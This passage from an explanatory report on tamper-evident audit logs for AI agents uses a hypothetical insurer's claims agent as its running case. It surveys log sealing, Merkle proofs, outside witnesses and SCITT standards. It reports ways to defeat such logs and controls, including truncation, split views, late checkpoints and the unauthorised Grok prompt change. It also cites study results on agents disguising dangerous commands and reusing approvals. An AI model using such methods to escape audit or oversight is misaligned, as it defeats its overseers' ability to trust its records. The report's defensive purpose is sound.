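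Newer designs make it possible to detect when entries have been cut from the end of a log. Ma and Tsudik keep one combined code for the whole log. Hoang, Wu and Yuan, in *Faster Yet Safer*, do the same with very little computation. They merge each new code into a running total by exclusive-or, a simple operation on bits, and discard the individual code. The engineer then finds only the total for 5,999 entries. To get the total for 5,980, the engineer would have to take out the last 19 codes, but those codes and the keys that made them are gone. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes Nitro, which prevents truncation by encrypting its codes and needs only 48 bytes of secret data per processor core.

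With a combined code, nobody can verify entry 7,412 alone, so in a dispute over one claim the insurer would have to produce the whole log, including other members' medical details. Ma and Tsudik's extended version also keeps the individual codes, but it needs extra protection so that an attacker cannot build a new combined code from them.

An attacker can also alter an entry before it is sealed. On Linux, the kernel puts a message about each event in a queue, and the sealing program collects it afterwards. Hoang and colleagues describe an attack, devised by Paccagnella and colleagues, that exploits this delay. The attacker triggers a burst of events to lengthen the queue, then gains administrator rights and rewrites the incriminating messages before they are sealed. The attack worked against every Linux logging system of the time, and the remedy was to seal messages inside the kernel before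 they enter the queue. At the insurer, the equivalent delay is the time an entry spends in the harness or on the network. An engineer who maintains the harness can edit entries there, and the log machine will seal the edited version.

No seal protects entries written after a break-in. Schneier and Kelsey state this limit, and Bindschaedler and colleagues repeat it for agents. With A_6000, the engineer can add an entry 6,040, with a valid code, in which Dr Osei confirms having reviewed the claim that morning. An investigator who knows when the break-in happened can disregard every later entry. The insurer should therefore store the log machine's sign-in records where its administrators cannot edit them.

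### Who can verify and who can forge

Anyone who holds A_0 can compute all later keys, and can therefore verify or rewrite the whole log. If the internal audit department holds A_0, a dishonest auditor is more dangerous than the engineer. Schneier and Kelsey avoid this by never giving auditors A_0. An auditor receives keys to decrypt particular entries and has to ask the trusted machine whether the codes are correct. The trusted machine must then be available for every check, and its administrator can still forge entries.

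Ma and Tsudik protect the log with two codes computed from unrelated starting keys. The auditor gets one key and the trusted machine keeps the other. An auditor who falsifies an entry can recompute only the code that uses the auditor's key, so the trusted machine detects the change when it checks the other code.

Signatures solve the problem more directly, because the key used to verify a signature cannot create one. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) used public-key cryptography to separate creating a log from verifying it, while still protecting old entries after a break-in. The usual objection is that signatures take too many resources. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, who worked on signatures for logs, describe earlier public-key schemes as demanding for both the machine that writes the log and whoever verifies it.

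| | Authentication codes with changing keys | Signatures with changing keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can verify | Holders of the starting key | Anyone with the public key |
| Who can forge old entries | Holders of the starting key, or of any old key from before the entry | Holders of an old private key from before the entry |
| Time to seal one entry | About 0.0002 milliseconds | 1 to 2 milliseconds |
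| Time to seal 10,000 entries | About 0.002 seconds | 10 to 20 seconds |

The timing for codes comes from Hoang and colleagues, who sealed 256-byte messages. The timing for signatures comes from Sharif and is for an ordinary signature with a fixed key. The comparison is rough because they used different machines and changing the signing key adds some work. Even so, 20 seconds of computing a day is no reason for the insurer to choose codes. Codes make more sense for an operating-system recorder, which may have to seal thousands of events a second.

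### Keeping the keys from administrators

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that signs data internally and does not release its private key. It stops an administrator from copying the key, but not necessarily from using it. If the log machine's account is allowed to request signatures, whoever controls that account can submit 600,000 rewritten entries overnight, and the module will sign them.

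It helps if the module numbers its signatures with a counter that only goes up, and signs the number too. A rewritten stretch of the log would then begin with a jump in the numbering. The people who configure the module should not also run the log machine, because one person could then reset both.

Sharif's draft handles custody of signing keys badly. Its optional signatures use the agent's own private key, ideally the same one that identifies the agent to other systems. This ties each entry to an agent, but it puts the key within reach of the software that runs the agent and every engineer who maintains that software. The recorder should have its own key.

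### Dividing the work between people

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of safeguards for American federal systems that many companies also use. Its control AC-5 covers separation of duties, which means dividing sensitive work so that nobody can abuse it without an accomplice. According to the guidance reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. At the insurer, whoever creates user accounts would have no rights on the log machine, and whoever runs the log machine could not create an account for the claims manager.

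Control AU-9 protects audit information. Open Security Architecture lists additions to it, including write-once media, storage on a physically separate system, cryptographic protection, and approval by two people before anyone moves or deletes a log. Another addition allows only a small group of privileged users to manage logging. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* explains that this is because privileged users who are themselves under audit may block logging or modify the records.

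NIST also sets baselines, which are the minimum controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. The moderate and high baselines include the small-group rule, but only the high one includes separate storage and cryptographic protection. None of them includes write-once media or two-person approval, so an organisation can meet the strictest baseline while a single administrator can still delete its log.

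Two-person approval fails if the approvers collude, so NIST suggests rotating them to make collusion harder. It also warns organisations to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person could endanger the public. The AU-9 version of two-person approval covers only moving and deleting logs, so the insurer should extend it to changing log settings, shortening retention, restoring the log machine from a backup and reconfiguring the hardware module.

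The agent's instructions belong on that list too, as an incident at xAI showed in 2025. On 14 May its chatbot, Grok, began answering unrelated questions on X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) the company admits that this change bypassed the review and promises additional checks. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) reports, so it had three months' warning that people could get round its review.

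Whoever changed Grok's prompt didn't need to alter a log. Even a perfectly sealed record of Grok's replies would show what it wrote but not why, unless the record also included the prompt. Similarly, an engineer at the insurer could raise the limit in rule 14 from $2,000 to $20,000 for one night and then restore it without altering a log entry. Each log entry should therefore include a hash of the instructions and rules in force, and each change to them should produce a sealed entry naming the person who made it and the person who approved it.

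xAI could date the change to within minutes, so it evidently had some record of it. But Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not disclose what happened to the staff involved, and outsiders had only its word that the change was unauthorised. The prompts have since appeared on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, according to The Decoder. This lets outsiders see what xAI publishes, though not whether the running chatbot uses the same text.

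### Write-once storage

Cryptography can reveal that someone deleted entries but cannot prevent it. Schneier and Kelsey note that preventing deletion requires hardware, such as write-once discs or a paper printout. They recall that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Discs would still be practical for the insurer. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day generates 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year, which fits on two recordable DVDs. This estimate excludes the text of messages and invoices, because Sharif's format stores only their hashes.

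Most companies will prefer a cloud store with a retention lock, where software blocks deletion for a set period. The insurer has to find out who may shorten that period. Amazon's S3 storage service, for example, offers two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can lift the lock early. In compliance mode, nobody, not even the account's most powerful user, can shorten the period, although closing the account still destroys the data.

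Even a strict lock protects only what is already in the store. An administrator can set a one-day retention period for future entries and delete them once it ends. They can also save an altered version of a log file under the same name. The original survives, but anyone who opens the file in the usual way sees the newer version. An auditor should ask for every version of each file and for the history of the retention settings.

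Privacy law complicates sealing, because people in the European Union can ask companies to erase their data. Sharif's draft handles this with "tombstones". The software destroys an entry's content but keeps its position and original hash, so that a verifier can accept the break in the chain. An insider could misuse this by deleting the content of entry 4,200 and labelling the deletion as an erasure request. The insider could not substitute a false approval this way, but could remove the embarrassing content and leave a log that still passes verification. Each tombstone should require approval from two people and refer to an erasure request that the company can produce.

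### What separating duties costs

Companies often object that separating duties slows down their work. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured how much it interferes with agents' tasks. In Jing's system, one component proposes an action, a fixed set of rules allows or refuses it, another component carries it out, and an independent auditor reviews the log. An operating-system sandbox adds another barrier. Attempts to disguise a dangerous command succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent acted directly and 7.7% of the time with the full system. The system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%).

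With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 22%. The cause was a mismatch between the rules and the sandbox over which folders the agent could write to, so the sandbox blocked actions that the rules allowed. Better configuration might prevent much of this problem. The sandbox also provided much of the protection, since 30.8% of the attacks succeeded without it.

When two processes wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 9.66% of the records were lost without an error message. With eight processes, the loss was 31.32%. A lock that admits one writer at a time stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower. The insurer would face the same choice between lost records and slower writes if several copies of its harness shared one hash chain, because each entry needs the fingerprint of the one before it.

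Approvals were easy to misuse. An early version of the system approved a description of an action rather than the exact file that would run. In two of seven tests, swapping the file after approval led to the deletion of a decoy. Another version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse old approvals. Jing fixed both problems by tying each approval to the exact bytes of the file and letting it work only once. Human approvals at the insurer should work the same way, so that permission to delete one log file in March cannot be used to delete another in April.

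These figures do not cover a dishonest administrator, because Jing assumed that the adversary was the agent and that it could not modify the rules or the log. They also do not measure how much time people spend on two-person approval. At the insurer, it would probably take little time, since administrators should rarely need to delete logs or shorten their retention.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

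Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. From 1999 it recorded sales and cash in thousands of branches, most of them run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster and in many cases prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases that relied on Horizon's records. Software faults had caused many of the shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash hundreds of the convictions.

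In December 2019 the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit and delete branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, they could also insert transactions that appeared to come from the branch itself. The Post Office had insisted for years that nobody could alter a branch's records remotely. Fujitsu staff had this access largely to fix faults, but it meant that a sub-postmaster who denied entering a transaction might be right, and nobody could tell from the branch records.

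The log of the support staff's own actions was little help because, until July 2015, it recorded only when users with the most powerful accounts signed in and out. A seal on the branch records would have exposed later edits, but not a transaction inserted under a sub-postmaster's identity, because the system would have sealed it like any other. Distinguishing an inserted transaction from the sub-postmaster's own would have required a signature made with a key that only the sub-postmaster held. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly recommend that a human approval of an agent's action carry a signature or token that ties the approver to that specific action. At the insurer, neither the claims manager nor an administrator could then enter Dr Osei's approval by typing it into a field.

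Stricter separation of duties inside Fujitsu could have restrained a rogue engineer. It would have done less to protect the sub-postmasters, because Fujitsu and the Post Office both had reasons to defend Horizon and together controlled the records that could have proved it wrong.

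## Lodging checkpoints with outside witnesses

The protections against insiders do not restrain the insurer, which can tell both approvers to approve and have the hardware module re-sign every entry since January. For the log to count as evidence against the insurer, the insurer has to keep sending checkpoints to an outside party whose copies it cannot change. A checkpoint is a short signed fingerprint of the whole log at one moment, and an outside party that keeps or countersigns it is a witness.

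### Linked timestamps

Cryptographers first faced the problem of an untrusted record-keeper when they tried to date documents. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with a service that keeps a copy of each document and records when it arrived. The service can read every document, has to store them all and may lose some. These problems mostly disappear if clients send only a hash, and the service adds the date, signs the result and sends it back. But the service can still help a dishonest client by signing a false date.

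Their solution was to link the certificates. Certificate n contains its number, the time t_n, the client's identity id_n, the submitted hash y_n and a link to the previous request:

L_n = (t_(n−1), id_(n−1), y_(n−1), H(L_(n−1)))

The service also tells each client who came next. To backdate a document to last Tuesday, the service would have to include the document's hash in the certificate issued right after it on Tuesday, but another client already has that certificate. The service can't date a document forward either, because the certificate would need hashes from requests it has not received yet. Anyone who suspects collusion can ask the next client for the next certificate, then the client after that, and so on. The only remaining fraud is a fake chain of certificates with more colluding clients than the most suspicious challenger would check.

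This is a hash chain whose links are held by strangers. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) combined many hashes into one and proposed printing it in a newspaper, which libraries would keep on microfilm. A company called Surety has used these ideas since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), which includes photographs of Haber in 2018 with the current hash circled in the New York Times. To change the records that hash covers, a forger would have to replace the newspaper in every library. Bayer and colleagues also suggested that a company could chain its own accounting records and send a single summary value outside at the end of each period, an arrangement much like the one the insurer needs.

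Bayer and colleagues also worked out how to renew a timestamp before its cryptography fails. The new stamp has to cover the document and the old certificate together. The 1991 paper had proposed stamping only the certificate with a newer method, but if the weakness is in the old hash function, a forger could then find a second document that fits the old certificate. When the insurer re-seals old entries, it should therefore rehash the entries themselves with a newer function and lodge the result while the old function is still sound.

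### Proofs from a Merkle tree

With a plain hash chain, the insurer would have to supply everything between the 14:00 and 15:00 checkpoints to show a witness that the later one extends the earlier. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses a Merkle tree instead. The logging software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. The root depends on every entry, and a checkpoint is essentially the root, the number of entries and a signature.

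The table shows a log that grows from three entries to seven. A is the hash of entry 1, B the hash of entry 2 and so on. AB is the hash of A and B together. A hash without a partner moves up unchanged.

| Level | After three entries | After seven entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single entries | A, B, C | A, B, C, D, E, F, G |
| Pairs | AB, C | AB, CD, EF, G |
| Groups of up to four | ABC (the root) | ABCD, EFG |
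| All seven | | ABCDEFG (the root) |

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose entry 2 is the refusal of claim 88-2041, and the member's lawyer has the text of that entry and the seven-entry checkpoint. The insurer supplies three hashes: A, CD and EFG. The lawyer then does the following:

1. Hash the text of entry 2 to get B.
2. Combine A and B to get AB.
3. Combine AB and CD to get ABCD.
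4. Combine ABCD and EFG, and compare the result with the root in the checkpoint.

If the insurer has changed the approval field since it signed the checkpoint, step 1 gives a different B and the final comparison fails. To make the comparison succeed, the insurer would have to find other hashes that lead to the same root, which is infeasible.

A consistency proof shows that a later checkpoint only added entries to an earlier one. A witness that holds the root ABC now receives the root ABCDEFG, and the insurer supplies AB, C, D and EFG. The witness combines AB and C and checks that this gives the old root. It then builds CD from C and D, ABCD from AB and CD, and the new root from ABCD and EFG. The same AB and C have to produce both roots, so the witness can tell, without seeing any entries, that the first three cannot have changed.

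These proofs stay small because doubling the log adds only about one hash to an inclusion proof. A year of the insurer's log has 3.65 million entries, so an inclusion proof needs about 22 hashes of 32 bytes, or 704 bytes. With a hash chain, the proof for a randomly chosen entry would need about 1.8 million hashes on average, or 58 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach measured a similar gap on a log of 80 million events, where their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes and a chain would have needed 800 megabytes. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, a rate that would process a day of the insurer's entries in about six seconds.

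The tree also supports searches. If the software marks every refusal over $2,000 and every hash above such a refusal in the tree, the regulator can ask for all of these refusals and get a proof that no marked entry is missing. The regulator should still draw some unmarked entries at random, because the insurer could have recorded a large refusal without the mark. The marking rules have to be in place when the log begins, so it helps to ask the regulator early what it will want to search for.

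### Two versions of one log

The insurer can still keep two trees. It could give the regulator checkpoints from a tree that records Dr Osei as approving the refusal, and show a court another tree that attributes the approval to rule 14. All the proofs within each tree would be valid. This is called a split view, and it comes to light only when someone compares checkpoints from the two trees. If two checkpoints signed by the insurer have the same number of entries but different roots, they prove that it signed two histories, and no expert has to interpret them.

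Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this with their Agent Flight Recorder by forking a log at ten positions. A hash chain and a Merkle tree on their own caught none of the forks, while comparison with roots already published on a blockchain caught all ten. This result follows from the mathematics, so it mainly confirms that their software works.

Someone still has to compare the checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach stress that if the log-keeper knows nobody will check a given checkpoint, it can freely alter whatever that checkpoint covers. Their design has clients pass every checkpoint to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. The auditors can divide the work and each check a random sample, because a log-keeper that tampers regularly will soon be caught.

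Members could act as witnesses by keeping their refusal letters, which have room for a printed code containing the log entry, its 704-byte proof and the next checkpoint. If the insurer later showed the regulator a different version of the log, a member could use any one of thousands of letters to show the discrepancy.

### What Certificate Transparency has learned

The web has relied on logs like these for more than a decade. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority has signed a certificate for it. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates. Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system that records certificates in public append-only logs. *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014) reports that these logs use Crosby and Wallach's design. An authority submits each certificate to several logs. Each log returns a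 signed promise to include it, and the major browsers reject certificates without such promises.

Outsiders run programs called monitors to watch the logs. A monitor downloads every certificate, recomputes the root and compares it with the one the log signed. It also looks for two different signed roots for the same number of entries. Website owners use monitors to find certificates they never requested. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitor, credits Certificate Transparency with exposing several untrustworthy certificate authorities, which browsers then stopped trusting.

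Certificate Transparency logs have failed fairly often, mostly by accident. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of which put the log permanently out of use. In four cases a log signed inconsistent roots, which looks the same as a split view. One case occurred because an operator had reused a live log's key for a test log, two because another operator had connected a test log to live storage, and one after a botched database recovery. Only one of the 23 failures began with a security compromise. An insurer could make any of these mistakes, and would then have to persuade a regulator that its two signed histories were an accident.

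On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor reported that a log called Yeti 2022 had signed a root that did not match its first 65,569,149 certificates. Ayer traced the error to one flipped bit in the hash of one certificate, probably from a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The operator could not repair the log, because it had already published the root and nobody can construct a certificate to fit a damaged hash. Web users noticed nothing, since certificates carry promises from more than one log. The insurer has only one log of its claims agent, so it should keep a second copy and recompute the root from that copy before it signs each checkpoint. Such losses still happen. Chrome retired Yeti 2025 after unrecoverable errors, as Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*.

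In six of the fatal failures, a log signed a promise to include a certificate and then never included it. Ayer recommends that a log return nothing until it has signed and stored a root that covers the new certificate. The insurer's log machine should likewise confirm an entry to the harness only once the entry is in the stored tree.

A checkpoint can reveal damage to a log but can't undo it. When Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, found wrong timestamps in one of its logs in 2021, Google had a full mirror with an original entry, according to the incident report *Oak 2022*. A witness that held only roots could have shown that something had changed, but not what the entry used to contain. If the insurer's whole log disappears in what the insurer says was a disk failure, its witnesses can't recover any of the 3.65 million entries, though they can prove the entries existed.

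The insurer also cannot copy public monitoring, the most useful part of the system, because nobody may publish members' medical claims as certificates are published. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* describes how, even on the web, the system falls short of the ideal in which all participants see the same list. A newer proposal, IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), has each authority keep a log of what it issues and lets outside "cosigners" sign views of it. This suits a private log better, because a witness can check consistency without reading the entries.

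### How many witnesses

Two open specifications describe how witnessing works. *tlog-checkpoint* forbids a log from signing a checkpoint inconsistent with an earlier one, meaning that no consistency proof can connect the two. Under *tlog-witness*, the log sends each new checkpoint to its witnesses with a consistency proof. Each witness checks the proof against the last checkpoint it recorded and, if the proof holds, returns a dated countersignature. Software can merge the countersignatures into one checkpoint, as the documentation at pkg.go.dev explains, and readers can require a minimum number of them.

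Suppose the insurer has 10 witnesses and readers require 7 countersignatures. Two conflicting histories need 14 countersignatures in total, so at least 4 witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. In general, with n witnesses and q required countersignatures, a split view needs at least 2q − n dishonest witnesses.

| Countersignatures required out of 10 | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
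| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

Requiring more signatures makes fraud harder, but it also means that fewer absent witnesses are enough to stop the log. Seven seems a reasonable compromise, provided the ten witnesses are independent. If four of them are subsidiaries or suppliers that depend on the insurer's business, the rule no longer protects against fraud. A careless witness can do the same harm as a dishonest one, because a witness that loses its records has nothing to compare the next checkpoint with and may sign a second history in good faith.

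Who picks the witnesses therefore matters. Haber and Stornetta's second scheme used the document's hash to select them at random from a large pool. If half the pool were corrupt and each document needed 40 signatures, a forger would have to try about a trillion versions of a document to find one whose hash selected only accomplices. An insurer with ten known witnesses can't use this scheme directly, but the regulator can choose the ten and set how many must sign before the log begins.

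### The gap between checkpoints

A witness protects only the entries that a checkpoint already covers. With hourly checkpoints, the insurer can have up to about 417 entries that no outsider has a fingerprint of, and it can change, delete or reorder them before the next checkpoint without anyone being able to tell. The table uses blockchain fees projected by Bindschaedler and colleagues to estimate what shorter gaps could cost the insurer. A second-layer network handles transactions more cheaply than Ethereum itself and later settles them on Ethereum.

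| Checkpoint | Entries open to rewriting | Checkpoints a year | Fees a year on Ethereum itself | Fees a year on a second-layer network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily | Up to 10,000 | 365 | About $2,500 | About $1 |
| Hourly | Up to 417 | 8,760 | About $60,000 | About $20 |
| Every minute | Up to 7 | 525,600 | About $3.6 million | About $1,200 |

These figures assume a price of $2,500 for one ether, Ethereum's currency, and the fee levels the researchers chose, so they could easily be several times too high or too low. The ratio between the two networks is more informative than the dollar amounts.

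Hourly checkpoints are enough for the knee scan, because more than a thousand of them covered the refusal before the member complained. They work less well when staff notice a problem within minutes. If the agent pays $50,000 to the wrong clinic at 14:03 and somebody spots it at 14:10, the insurer has 50 minutes to alter the record before the next checkpoint. An extra checkpoint straight after every large payment would remove most of that time and take little extra work.

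The insurer can also widen the gap between checkpoints on purpose by lodging one late. Bindschaedler and colleagues list strategic delay among the limits of their system, and observe that only someone who watches the schedule will catch it. If the 15:00 checkpoint arrives at 17:30, the insurer has had the chance to rewrite any of the nearly 1,500 entries made since 14:00. Each witness should know when to expect a checkpoint and report a late one to the regulator, whatever reason the insurer gives.

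### Choosing a witness

| Witness | Cost to the insurer | Independence | What it learns | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer, such as an employer that buys cover for its staff | Almost none | Good | Number of entries and root | May lose its checkpoints or never look at them |
| Regulator | Almost none | Very good | Number of entries and root | Has to run a reliable service |
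| Timestamp service | Low | Good, though the insurer pays it | One hash and the time it arrived | Will stamp two conflicting histories |
| Public log that others run | Low | Depends on its operator | The public sees the number of entries and the root | Its operator can show split views too |
| Public blockchain | About $20 to $60,000 a year for hourly checkpoints | Very good | The public permanently sees roots and their timing | The insurer can use a second, undeclared account |

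A customer can be a useful witness even if it is in dispute with the insurer, because it can't forge a checkpoint without the insurer's signing key. At worst, it can withhold one. A regulator needs less than 2 megabytes to store a year of hourly checkpoints at about 200 bytes each.

The privacy risk is limited, because the root reveals nothing about the claims. However, a competitor watching a public log could see from the number of entries how busy the claims agent is from hour to hour, and could guess that a sudden jump means a surge in claims.

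A timestamp service establishes that a root existed at a certain time, but usually doesn't check one root against another, so the insurer could have two histories stamped every hour and decide later which to show. But it would have to write the second history within the hour, before it knew which claims would end in court, so an ordinary timestamp still offers decent protection against falsification in hindsight.

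Blockchains have a similar weakness, because readers have to know which account on the chain is the real one. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, public-chain anchoring is the only one of the five options they compare that requires no prior agreement on whom to trust, but in their design the operator announces its account separately. An insurer with a second account could publish two histories and announce whichever it preferred after a dispute began. The regulator should therefore record the account in advance, but parties who can agree on an account could usually have agreed on a witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues also think a transparency log or a timestamp service may be cheaper and simpler for parties with an auditor they both accept. An insurer and its regulator have known each other for years, so they probably don't need a blockchain, but two companies whose agents dealt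 with each other once, without any contract about logs, might need one.

The witness is a central feature of halo-record, a small open-source Python package that chains an agent's actions and sends a witness only the number of records and the latest hash. Its documentation acknowledges that an operator can delete a bad day's records and re-seal the chain, and that a witness you run yourself convinces only you. But it overstates the witness check by describing it as a test of completeness. A count and a hash can only expose the deletion of records they already covered when the witness received them. They cannot reveal an action that the agent's owner never recorded, because the count never included it. The witness also cannot confirm on its own that one hash extends another, because the package uses a chain rather than a tree, so someone has to run that check later on the full chain.

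*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Brian Kuan, the package's author, plans to fund the work by selling a hosted witness service. The vendors whose logs it witnesses would presumably pay for it, much as companies pay their own financial auditors. Kuan says vendors would volunteer because "it closes deals", though so far most users are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

### Where the SCITT standards stand

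Witnessing would be easier to buy and to demand if everyone used the same formats. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a working group on this called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). In June 2026 the group published its main document, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). In this architecture, an issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service, which checks the signature, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof. Certificate Transparency is a special case of this design.

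The design suits the insurer because an issuer can register the hash of a sensitive statement instead of its text, and can register the same statement with several services. Readers can also check a receipt offline. But receipts must support inclusion proofs, while consistency proofs are optional, so a reader with a single receipt can't tell whether the service has shown other people a different log. Only an auditor with access to the service's log can find that out. If the insurer runs the transparency service itself, it still has no outside witness.

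The supporting standards are arriving quickly. The receipt format became a standard on 30 June and a format for signing hashes followed on 13 July, according to IETF (2026) slides from the working group's July meeting. A common interface for submitting statements has been approved and is with the editors. According to IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, one type of receipt goes to the IETF's steering group on 17 December, and the working group posted its draft of another on 21 November.

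There is no such agreement on what an agent's record should contain. About half of the 39 related documents on the same list concern AI, and those are individual proposals that the group has not adopted. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the company that operates the agent sign its records and an independent custodian of evidence run the transparency service. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposes registering receipts outside the company to prevent split views and stop companies cutting off the end of a log. Either design could mean registering every material action. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) has the company keep its own log and sign a small checkpoint that commits to the whole history. This seems the best fit for the insurer, which would lodge 8,760 checkpoints a year instead of 3.65 million entries.

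At the July meeting, Mih also reported on tests in which seven parties tried to verify each other's records. They succeeded in several combinations, and in one test two logs issued valid receipts for the same statement. But every party had its own rule for turning a record into bytes before hashing it. One party had trouble because software can hash an identifier either as raw bytes or as text. Two programs can therefore compute different fingerprints for the same unaltered refusal, and a checker could mistake the difference for tampering. Until the group agrees on a common rule, the insurer should publish its exact rule, with worked examples, when it starts lodging checkpoints.

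### What the insurer never submits

Crosby and Wallach designed their log for clients that don't trust the log-keeper, and they assume that clients behave correctly when they submit an event. At the insurer, the harness is the client. The insurer owns both the harness and the log, so this assumption fails against the insurer, the adversary the witnesses are meant to catch. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their system detects a missing batch of entries, but not an event that never reached the recorder. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency doesn't prevent dishonest issuers but makes them accountable for what they signed.

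If the harness logs a false approval by Dr Osei at 14:03, the 15:00 checkpoint will cover that entry, and all ten witnesses can honestly countersign the checkpoint. The insurer can then no longer retract the false entry, which may help the member if Dr Osei later testifies to having been on holiday. If the insurer had switched off logging before its agent read 4,000 psychiatric notes, the witnesses would hold a weekend of punctual, consistent checkpoints with no record of the reads.

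## Comparing the log with a second record

The entry numbers don't reveal the missing weekend either, since the harness gives each event it records the next number. To discover that something is missing, an auditor has to compare the log with a second record of the same events, kept by a writer that the suspect does not control.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) put the distinction as "integrity is not coverage". They cite a provider of verification services that checked its own records of 3,413 public web addresses. For 74 of them, its software had received exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it would read. The fingerprints were correct, and a witness could have countersigned them, but they may have covered only the beginning of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to include a declaration of whether the observation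 finished, what population it came from, and what it excluded and why. The insurer could declare, for example, that its log covers every change to a claim but no reads of medical notes. This would at least warn the reader, but somebody would still have to test the declaration, because the insurer writes it.

### Two worlds, one log

Zhao proves that no one can establish from a log alone that the log is complete. Suppose the insurer claims that a doctor approved every refusal above $2,000 in November. Zhao uses "world" to mean one possible history of the month together with the records it left. The table applies the argument to two worlds.

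| | World 1 | World 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals above $2,000 | Two, both with a doctor's approval | The same two, and a third that no doctor saw |
| The insurer's log | Two refusals, two approvals | Two refusals, two approvals |
| Seals, checkpoints and countersignatures | Valid | Valid, and identical to those in World 1 |
| Is the insurer's claim true? | Yes | No |
| Log of an independent gateway to the claims database | Two refusals | Three refusals |

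Call a rule for judging claims sound if it answers "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The proof then takes four steps:

1. A rule that reads only the insurer's log, with its seals and checkpoints, reads the same material in both worlds.
2. It therefore gives the same answer in both.
3. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2, and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1.
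4. A sound rule has to answer "undecidable" in both.

The argument works for any log, because there could always be one more violation that the harness never recorded. A sound rule that uses only the suspect's own records can therefore never return "supported". This holds whether the log has two entries or 3.65 million faultless ones, and adding a hundred witnesses doesn't change it.

If only the harness records that Dr Osei approved a refusal, the records could be the same even if Dr Osei never saw the claim. The insurer therefore needs a second record of the approvals as well as the refusals.

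Zhao's model generously assumes that the independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the suspect cannot alter or forge this record. It also assumes that the suspect may leave actions out of its own log but never invents any. Dropping this last assumption would only add possible worlds, so it would not make a log trustworthy on its own.

The proof rules out certainty, but financial auditors routinely accept less, using samples and thresholds to decide when the remaining doubt is small enough. Zhao does not discuss either method. An auditor who has inspected the harness and found no way to switch off logging may reasonably think that World 1 is much more likely than World 2. That confidence comes from the inspection, and the number of valid seals does not increase it.

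### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao applies the three verdicts to an invented case, modelled on a law firm, in which an agent summarises the documents in a matter folder and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditor cannot check this claim as it stands, so they first specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

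The narrower claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March fell within a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash, and that a signed-in person approved the grant before the email went out. The claim excludes emails without attachments, and one approval may cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. An operator that settles these points only after reading the records can choose a version of the claim that it passes.

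The verdicts work as follows:

- *Supported* requires evidence that the records captured every email in scope, and that each one complied.
- *Contradicted* requires one authenticated email in scope that broke the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- *Undecidable* covers everything else, and the auditor has to name the record that is missing.

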